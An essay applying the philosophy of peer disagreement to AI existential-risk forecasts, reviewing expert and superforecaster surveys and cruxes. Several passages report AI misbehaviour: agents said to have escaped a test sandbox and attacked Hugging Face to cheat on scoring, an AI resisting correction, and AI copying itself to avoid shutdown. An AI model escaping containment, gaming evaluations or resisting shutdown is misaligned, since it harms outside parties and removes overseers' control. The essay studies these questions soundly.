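# Peer disagreement about AI risk predictions and whether it undermines belief

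## What is an epistemic peer, and what is disputed about AI risk?

Peer disagreement is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The problem is whether and how you should revise your opinion when you learn that someone as well placed as you to answer a question has answered it differently. Philosophers have worked on it in detail only since the start of this century, mostly with examples from arithmetic, history, religion and morality. Predictions about artificial intelligence raise the same problem because people who know the same arguments give very different probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity.

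The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a dispute of this kind. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Both groups read background material and debated online and by video for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss) by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics.

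Suppose Ines, from the middle of one group, says 20%, and Paul, from the middle of the other, says 0.1%. They have read the same things, and each can state the other's case fairly. Should learning the other's figure make Ines worry less and Paul worry more? That depends on whether they are peers and on what their numbers refer to.

### Epistemic peers

Philosophers define an epistemic peer in two ways. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts two people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines a peer by performance, as someone you count as good as you at evaluating the claim.

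The same people usually qualify as peers on both accounts, but *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* gives an exception. A professional mathematician and an ordinary adult both work out 4 × 12. The mathematician has far more mathematical skill, so an account that compares abilities ranks her as the superior. Yet the two are equally likely to get 48, and it seems odd to say that either should defer to the other about the answer. A very intelligent and well-read person can also have a blind spot for one subject, which makes them less likely to be right about it than their general ability suggests. Both cases favour defining peers by their likelihood of being right. Evidence and ability still matter, because they are usually all you have for estimating that likelihood.

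The likelihood account also works better for people who are unequal in several respects at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors that affect how likely someone is to judge correctly, including background knowledge, time spent, bias and distraction, and notes that a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. This could have happened in the 2023 project, where the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours and the worried participants 31, but the worried participants were all specialists and most of the sceptics were not. Ines and Paul could be peers despite such differences, or because the differences happen to balance. Peerhood also doesn't require perfect equality. As Kelly points out, people can count as the same height without matching to the last millimetre.

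An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you are to be right about a given question, judged before you learn that you disagree. If you could judge this afterward, you could easily demote anyone who disagreed with you. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is very confident that global warming is happening and thinks Taylor is just as likely to judge the matter correctly. This person would still say that if Taylor turned out to deny global warming, Taylor would almost certainly be wrong, with a probability over 95%. By contrast, two students, Danny and Janice, know their record on the homework problems where their answers differed: Danny was right 40% of the time, Janice was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. When they next differ, Danny has no reason to think he is more likely than Janice to be right.

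Suppose you and another person each have a probability *r* of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and you make your mistakes independently. The probability that you are right and she is wrong is *r*(1 − *r*), and the probability of the reverse is the same. So once you learn that you disagree, you are each equally likely to be right, however reliable you both are. To reach 95% in the Taylor case, you have to use your own grounds for believing in global warming as evidence about which of you is wrong. Much of the philosophical debate about disagreement is over whether you may do that.

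### Credence, belief and knowledge

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain has a credence of 0.6 in rain. Everyday belief is coarser, because you believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. Knowledge requires more than belief, since the claim must also be true and can't be just a lucky guess.

"Undermines" therefore means something different for credence, belief and knowledge. An undermined credence should move to another number, and an undermined belief should give way to suspended judgment. Saying that your knowledge is undermined is a weaker charge, because you may still think the claim true, perhaps with some reason, even though you no longer know it. Disagreement can also undermine a credence without undermining the belief. In an example from *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, you are extremely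 confident that people have free will, while your peer Laura only just believes that they do not. If you split the difference with her, your credence falls, but you still believe in free will.

The distinction matters a good deal for Ines and Paul. Both think AI probably will not cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so they disagree about that claim only in their credences. If they met halfway, both would say about 10%, which would halve Ines's figure and multiply Paul's by a hundred. For Paul, then, losing confidence in his view means becoming more worried. Averaging is only one way of pooling, that is, combining several people's probabilities into one, and other ways give quite different results. There is also no credence that obviously represents suspended judgment here, since 50%, which might look neutral, is far higher than either of theirs. They do have related ordinary beliefs,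 for example that AI is one of the gravest dangers of the century, or that fears of extinction are overblown, and arguments about belief and knowledge apply more directly to these.

A person can also respond well to a disagreement and still end up with a bad opinion. If Ines reached 20% by careless reasoning, she might adjust by exactly the right amount after hearing from Paul, but her new figure would still depend on that reasoning.

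### Conciliationism and the steadfast view

Sarah McGrath gives a much-discussed example, quoted in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2019). You and your friend Alice plan to take a train together. You think it leaves at a quarter past the hour, and she thinks it leaves at half past. If you know that Alice used an old timetable, or that she is often careless about such things, you can reasonably conclude that the mistake is hers. But if you know nothing like that, and as far as you can tell you are both equally likely to be wrong, McGrath concludes that you do not know when the train leaves, even if your time is correct.

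Your memory of reading "quarter past" on the timetable is a reason to think Alice is wrong. Cosker-Rowland explains that it cannot count, because it is the basis of the belief in dispute and Alice could cite a memory of her own. You need a disagreement-independent reason, meaning a reason to think the other person is mistaken that is not part of your original case for your belief. The fact that Alice's timetable was old would be such a reason, as would finding out that she was drunk.

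Conciliationism is the view that learning a peer disagrees should reduce your confidence. In its best-known form, the equal weight view, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. The steadfast view is that you may keep your belief despite a peer's disagreement, at least when you reasoned well. Kelly defends a version of this view for people who have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments.

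You and Alice can settle your disagreement by checking the current timetable. Ines and Paul have nothing so simple to check, partly because each of their figures combines answers to several questions.

### The empirical questions inside "AI risk"

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) break the case for catastrophe into two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, the systems' own goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The probability of destruction is the chance that all four fail, found by multiplying the chance that each fails given that the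 earlier ones have.

Multiplying probabilities can turn moderate differences into enormous ones. Someone who gives each protection a two-in-three chance of failing arrives at an overall probability of about 20%, while someone who gives each an 18% chance arrives at about 0.1%. They differ by less than a factor of four at each step, yet their final estimates are as far apart as those of Ines and Paul. Real forecasters may not spread their differences so evenly, so it helps to consider each question separately.

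Whether people disagree about when very capable AI will arrive depends on how capable they mean. In the Forecasting Research Institute project, both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond humans in everything that matters.

**Will AI act against human interests?** Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to come into conflict with humans because resources are scarce and people will try to control the systems. Some optimists reply that AI need not have the drives that would set it against anyone, because engineers design it, whereas animals evolved. This is a causal disagreement about what sort of goals a given way of building a system tends to produce.

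**Can people correct it?** Researchers call one part of this the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a capable system that lets people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading informal and mathematical statements of the problem support fears of existential catastrophe. The problem could be hard to solve without leading to catastrophe. Correction matters even for an AI that starts out with the right aims. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lays out a probability tree that includes a path where AI takes control, shares human goals and still leads to disaster. In its example, rapid growth brings on severe climate change, people see that they need to change course, and the AI resists.

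People often use the same phrase for outcomes that differ in severity. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of the human ability to make meaningful choices, over a span of a few thousand years, but exclude a world where AI merely holds political control. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the 2023 project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses a narrower definition. It requires extinction, or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Two people could agree on everything that will happen and still give different estimates because they used different definitions. The route to disaster also varies. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with a gradual build-up of AI-related damage to economies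 and political institutions, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Someone who thinks a takeover is far-fetched might find the gradual route quite likely.

These four questions are about facts rather than values. More evidence about AI would not settle questions of value, such as how much human extinction would matter, whether it would be worse than the deaths of nearly everyone, and how much present people should give up to make it less likely. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study held that policy should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%, since both are "too damn high". That person could accept Ines's practical conclusions while rejecting her forecast. However, the definition of an outcome can include a value judgement. Whether the human population falls below a million is a matter of fact, but deciding whether people have lost "meaningful"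 choices requires judging which choices are meaningful.

Some evidence suggests that the public argument is mostly about the empirical questions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the basic points of conflict concerned causes and effects, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The 11% is probably the least reliable figure, because speakers often leave their values unsaid and the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. It is at least consistent with the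 2023 project, where the main differences were also about how AI will develop and how people will respond.

### Predicting something that can happen only once

An empirical claim is one whose truth depends on how the world turns out to be, and observation can provide evidence for or against it. It can be about a one-time event. Kelly gives the example of whether President Truman decided to drop the atomic bomb on Japan partly to intimidate the Soviet Union. Well-qualified historians disagree about his motives, but there is a fact about what they were. Whether he was morally justified is a separate question. "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100" is the same kind of claim, except that it concerns the future.

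A single event does not allow the usual test of a forecaster. You can check a weather forecaster by collecting all the days on which she gave a 20% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about a fifth of them. There is no such collection for human extinction. If the year 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, an outcome to which Ines gave 80% and Paul gave 99.9%, that will favour his forecast over hers by only about 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour hers by 200 to 1, but few people or none would be left to notice. Under the definition that Rosenberg and colleagues used, an observer who saw civilisation in ruins in 2100 would also have to wait a million years to be sure that the collapse counted as a catastrophe.

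So Ines's 20% is an opinion about a matter of fact, and evidence can support it well or badly, even though counting outcomes will never show whether 20% was right. Some of that evidence will come from forecasts the participants made that come due by 2030, which anyone will be able to score. One is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a good record on such questions should make people trust the same forecasters about 2100.

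## How far apart are informed people, and does discussion bring them together?

Ines and Paul represent two small groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together because the groups disagreed. In larger surveys, answers range from about 0.1% to 100%, and many people fall between the two groups. The figures also depend on whom the researchers asked, which outcome they described and what deadline they set.

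### Estimates since late 2024

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after excluding people it had invited by mistake. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

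Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the researchers' estimates as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of them said 1% or less and about a quarter said 25% or more. Most of these researchers agree that the chance is at least 1%, which would be an enormous risk by the standards of any other technology, so Hanania goes a little too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything. The group's overall estimate also depends heavily on how the answers are pooled. The median is 10%, but the average is 18% because a minority of very high answers pulls it up.

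Opinion may have shifted less than the change in the median suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The median doubled in a year, while the mean rose by about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of them move up one step.

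Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey responded, so worried researchers might have answered more often than others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit when they were asked about extinction. And respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%. This last result is good evidence that the most worried researchers did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence about the mean, because a few very high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. The median also seems less informed if people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as those who had.

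Other biases may run in the opposite direction. Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed its questions, and reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. AI Impacts tried three versions of its extinction question in 2023, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. But in a survey of the public connected with an earlier forecasting tournament, rephrasing the question moved the median estimate of existential risk from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. Researchers are presumably more used to numbers than the public, but some who write "5%" may mean only that the danger is small and they can't rule it out.

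People who work on these dangers give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, agreed to publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question did not specify AI as the cause. Most of the participants had already chosen to work on such risks, so their average is weak evidence of what a neutral expert would think. Their disagreement is more surprising, because they read much of the same material and attend the same meetings. Half of the estimates fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

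Some of that range comes from different uses of the word "disempowerment". One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's existed.

Self-selected groups can give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a question adapted from AI Impacts with an audience at Harvard University, whose average estimate before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend and was not a representative sample of informed people, and the organisers had added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded.

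Some experts refuse to give a number. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the chance at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group held that far too little is known to make any estimate. Surveys that collect only percentages leave this third group out, and anyone who wants to average their own estimate with their peers' has no figure from this group to include.

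Estimates by named researchers are hard to compare for the same reasons. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who fully expected regulation could accept Williams's figure and still think extinction unlikely.

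AI systems agree much more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of putting the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median was 10%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is weak evidence that the risk is 10%, because models train on much of the same text, including reports of the human surveys. Their combined answers may therefore provide little more evidence than a single answer would.

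### Disagreement between people and doubt within them

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Panellists can express their uncertainty by giving a range of outcomes. The total variance of a pooled forecast equals the variance between the panellists' average predictions plus the average variance within each panellist's forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which drew on 339 experts, each part made up about half of the total. So if the panellists all came to share the same central prediction, about half of the uncertainty would remain.

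This split does not carry over exactly to forecasts of extinction, because each is a single probability. Still, it suggests that disagreement is only part of what makes the future of AI hard to predict. Individual experts are also very unsure, and many would not be greatly surprised if someone else's central prediction turned out to be better.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.4%. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic about smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that they gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven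 event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, against 62% from the experts. Both groups expect serious accidents, but they disagree about how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity.

Experts can come close to consensus when the threshold for catastrophe is low. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* gives the study's definition of catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The experts judged that, if things went on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Paul could accept these judgements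 without changing his estimate of 0.1%.

### The 2022 tournament

Researchers began systematically comparing experts and superforecasters on this subject in 2022, with the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and could revise them. Karger, one of the organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they asked separately about extinction and catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold that the panel used later. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For catastrophe, the figures were about 12% and 2.1%, and months of discussion did not close the gap between the two groups.

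The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 barely rose, from 2.1% in 2022 to 2.4% in the later panel in 2026, over four years in which AI advanced enormously. Their median for 2030 rose from 0.01% to 0.1%. The experts' figure for 2100 fell from about 12% to 5%, which would narrow the gap between the two groups from almost sixfold to twofold.

Much of this apparent convergence could come from the two studies using different experts, so it would be rash to credit debate for it. The experts in the tournament were unusual in that 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The panel draws on a broader group of computer scientists, economists and technologists.

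The main estimates are as follows:

| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| Panel superforecasters, May–June 2026 | Same | 2100 | 2.4% |
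| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried participants, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical participants, 2023 | Same | 2100 | 0.12% |

The last two rows show the largest gap because the organisers of the 2023 project recruited people for their opposing views.

### Eight weeks of argument

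The tournament's participants may have continued to disagree because they had not engaged with each other enough. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 project partly to test this. It recruited the specialists who were worried about AI risk through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the work. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours each on the project and had to work out why they disagreed. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well.

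At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. After eight weeks, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 250 times the sceptics' median to about 170 times.

Even that small movement was only partly due to the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Those three might have changed their minds just as much without meeting a sceptic.

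This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the two sides would agree if they only listened to each other. It is weaker evidence about disagreement in general, since there were only 22 participants and the organisers had picked them from opposite ends of the range of views. Someone at 3% might be easier to move than someone at 0.1% or 25%. The project also doesn't show that either side was unreasonable to keep its view, since people may not change their minds because they are stubborn or because they learned little that was new to them.

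The groups came much closer when the institute asked how likely AI was to have severe negative effects over the next thousand years, including human extinction, a fall of more than half in the population or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median was 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the sceptics. This question changed both the deadline and the range of outcomes, so these figures can't show how much each change narrowed the gap. Sceptics who give a 30% chance of something so bad can hardly believe that AI is harmless. Many of them think that disaster will take longer or fall short of extinction.

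### What evidence would move them

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger risk. They concentrated on questions that would have an answer by 2030, and estimated the chance of catastrophe given each possible answer. The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The median pair of one worried participant and one sceptic differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of catastrophe. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce this gap to about 21.5 points on average, a reduction of only about 5%.

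The effect is so small partly because a question can be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. If Ines is consistent, her estimate today is the average of the estimates she would have after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The same goes for Paul. If they agree on how likely a yes is, the average gap between them after the answer can't be smaller than the gap today, because any answer that brings them closer must be balanced by the other answer driving them apart.

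For example, suppose Ines thinks a yes is 60% likely, and her estimate would rise to 28% after a yes and fall to 8% after a no. Paul thinks a yes is 10% likely, and his estimate would rise to 0.55% or fall to 0.05%. Their estimates today work out at 20% and 0.1%. A no would cut the gap from about 20 points to 8, while a yes would widen it to 27, because Paul starts so low that even a more than fivefold increase adds less than half a point. The best real question removed only 5% of the gap, which suggests that the two sides mostly expected similar things by 2030, or that a surprise would not teach them much about 2100.

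The answer to a crux can still change one person's forecast a great deal. At least half of each group had a question whose answer would be worth at least 5–10% as much to them as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The institute gives the example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25%, and an event with a 20% chance of occurring. The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event occurred and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, a question of similar value would move the estimate to about 3.4% or 0.4%, depending on the answer.

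The deeper disagreements were harder to turn into questions that would have answers by 2030. The institute identifies four: how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant respect, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger.

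Events in 2026 bear on some of these. In July, OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was marked and how to cheat on it. Insider.gr adds that OpenAI's researchers did not know about the break-in while running the test, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

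The METR crux is the closest match. Agents that can escape from a test and coordinate an attack have some of the relevant abilities, but a system that breaks out while nobody is looking may not survive once people try to switch it off. The wording of the crux is also open to interpretation. Avoiding shutdown could mean running copies with several cloud providers, so that a new one starts when another goes down, or it could mean breaking into secure computing centres and running there undetected, which is much harder for a large model that needs specialised hardware.

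The incidents give some support to both sides of the disagreement about AI goals. The agents attacked an outside company to get a high score, and worried researchers have long predicted that AI systems would use harmful means to reach ordinary ends. A sceptic can answer that cheating on a test is very different from wanting to get rid of humanity, and that poor containment was the cause. How much each side should change its view depends on how likely it thought such an event was beforehand. The superforecasters on the panel already expected serious AI accidents, so another near miss gives them little reason to raise their estimates of the risk of extinction.

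The aftermath is some evidence of how society responds to warnings. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Sceptics had expected warnings to produce such reactions. Irving thought this was too little, since in his view each company could stop without waiting for the others. These events don't show whether an advanced AI could kill everyone, and they are only indirect evidence of how soon one will far exceed human abilities.

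The existing surveys also don't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. AI Impacts gathered its answers in 2024, and the panel finished its questions on catastrophe on 10 June 2026, weeks before the attack. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a later poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. A single small poll can't show how much of this concern predates the summer's events.

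### Why the gap persists

One explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts offers some support. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least concerned about AI safety were also the least familiar with such concepts.

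The causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. AI Impacts' result also counts against a large effect of familiarity, because researchers who had barely thought about the subject had the same median as the rest. The two surveys don't flatly contradict each other, because one measured knowledge of particular concepts and the other measured time spent thinking about the subject. But unfamiliarity can't explain the result of the 2023 project, where the sceptics could state the worried side's case and their median still hardly moved. Teaching people the arguments may change the minds of some who have never heard them, but it is unlikely to do much for someone like Paul.

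Another explanation is that the two sides have different beliefs about what causes what, which was the most common source of conflict in the podcast study by Koçak, Puranam and Truong. This explanation fits the 2023 project better, since two of its four main disagreements, over what goals AI systems will develop and how society will react to warnings, are clearly about causes. Different causal beliefs also explain why exchanging facts achieves so little. Someone who thinks the underlying problem gets worse as AI improves will see a laboratory accident as a sign of things to come, while someone who thinks engineers usually fix what goes wrong will see the same accident as a useful lesson. But the podcast study covers only what speakers said in public. It can't show that their causal beliefs produced their forecasts, since people also find causal stories to support conclusions they already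 hold.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and escapes human control. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. In a joint article in November 2025, the two sides agreed that a much stronger form of AI would not be a normal technology if it were built and put to use in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has yet found a way to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of their remaining disagreement was about whether this stronger AI is near and how quickly its effects would spread.

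The panel's figures give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement could come from different expectations about the speed of AI progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. That fivefold difference is large, but the medians of the two groups in 2023 differed by a factor of about 170. Forecasters on the panel also disagreed about what would happen if progress were rapid, and some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

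The remaining differences are older and more general than the debate about AI. The sceptics in the 2023 project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity look improbable. The worried participants started from the observation that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. A person's starting point matters a great deal when there is no record of past cases to correct it, and eight weeks of discussing AI is unlikely to change how someone thinks about history or theory.

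The near-agreement over a thousand years fits this account well. Sceptics who mainly doubt that enormous changes happen quickly should come closer to the worried side when the deadline is far off. The thousand-year question also included outcomes short of extinction, which should have narrowed the gap too. A difference in familiarity would not explain this pattern, because someone who has never understood the danger has little reason to find it likely over a longer period.

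Social ties probably play a part as well. The worried participants in 2023 came through a single network, and the tournament's experts had far more contact with effective altruism than the superforecasters did. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether other people like them would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thinks this is mostly because such a change would signal new information, though it accepts that some participants may simply want to agree with people they respect. Both sides were therefore willing to treat other people's opinions as evidence, but mainly the opinions of people who already thought as they did.

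## Should you move towards a peer who disagrees, and how far?

Eight weeks of argument hardly changed the views of the two groups in the 2023 project. This isn't very surprising, since people often keep their opinions after a debate, but it doesn't settle whether Ines and Paul would be right to keep theirs. Conciliationists and defenders of the steadfast view answer differently, mainly because they disagree about what counts as a good reason to discount someone's opinion.

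### The restaurant bill

The best-known example in favour of conciliation comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You and four friends finish dinner, agree on a 20% tip and decide to split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, but one friend gets $45. You have both done this many times, and when your answers differed she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is tired, has drunk more than the other or feels unusually sure of the answer. Christensen concludes that you should lose confidence in $43 and gain confidence in $45, until you think the two answers are about equally likely.

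Arithmetic has definite answers, so he adds a case that is closer to a disputed forecast. Two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data and apply the same models, which takes some judgement. One arrives at a 55% chance of rain and the other at 45%. Before they began, each would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to have made the mistake. Each also knew that they would find their own reasoning convincing. So when they do, they learn nothing new about who is right and have no reason to change their initial assessment.

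Elga argues for the equal weight view by asking what would happen if you repeatedly favoured your own judgement. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without learning the results, and you think she is as good at it as you are. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you could be almost certain that you had the better record. You would have concluded that you are the better judge merely by comparing her answers with your own. Elga thinks this would be absurd even if you really had judged the races better.

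Richard Feldman draws a more sceptical conclusion. On Lougheed's (2019) summary, he holds that you ought to suspend judgement about any belief that a peer disputes. Kelly (2011) quotes his appeal to symmetry in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. Feldman thinks that if someone just as sensible and careful as you has reviewed the same information and reached the opposite conclusion, an honest description of the situation would privilege neither of you.

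### Why your own argument doesn't count against the other person

All of these arguments depend on the requirement that your reason for discounting a peer's opinion be independent of the disagreement. Christensen allows many such reasons. For example, if a friend is certain that her son is the best violinist in his school, you can discount her opinion because parents tend to overrate their children. You would know that about parents even if you had never heard the boy play.

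Without the requirement, the first meteorologist could reason that the data support 55%, so her colleague, who said 45%, has made a mistake and can be ignored. Her colleague could dismiss her in the same way. This reasoning would work against any number of people, however competent. Christensen imagines that all 17 of your dining companions are brilliant at mental arithmetic and agree on $45. If you stayed just as confident in $43, you would be grossly irrational, even if $43 later turned out to be correct. The same reasoning would let someone who thought AI harmless dismiss every worried expert, and let someone certain of doom dismiss every sceptic.

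The requirement seems too strict when the other answer is ridiculous. Suppose your friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. You can surely ignore her, but the obvious reason, that $450 can't be right, is part of your own reasoning about the bill. Christensen replies that you have another reason to ignore her. You have compared the answer with the total, a check that goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic, and she probably hasn't. This reason concerns the methods each of you used, and it would favour anyone who had made the check.

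Elga handles such cases by asking what you would have said beforehand. Before doing the sum, you would probably have said that if your friend's answer struck you as insane, the mistake was likely to be hers. But if your answer strikes her as insane too, and in past cases like this each of you has had to back down about half the time, then you are again equally likely to be wrong. So if Paul finds 20% absurd and Ines finds 0.1% absurd, neither can rely on that reaction alone.

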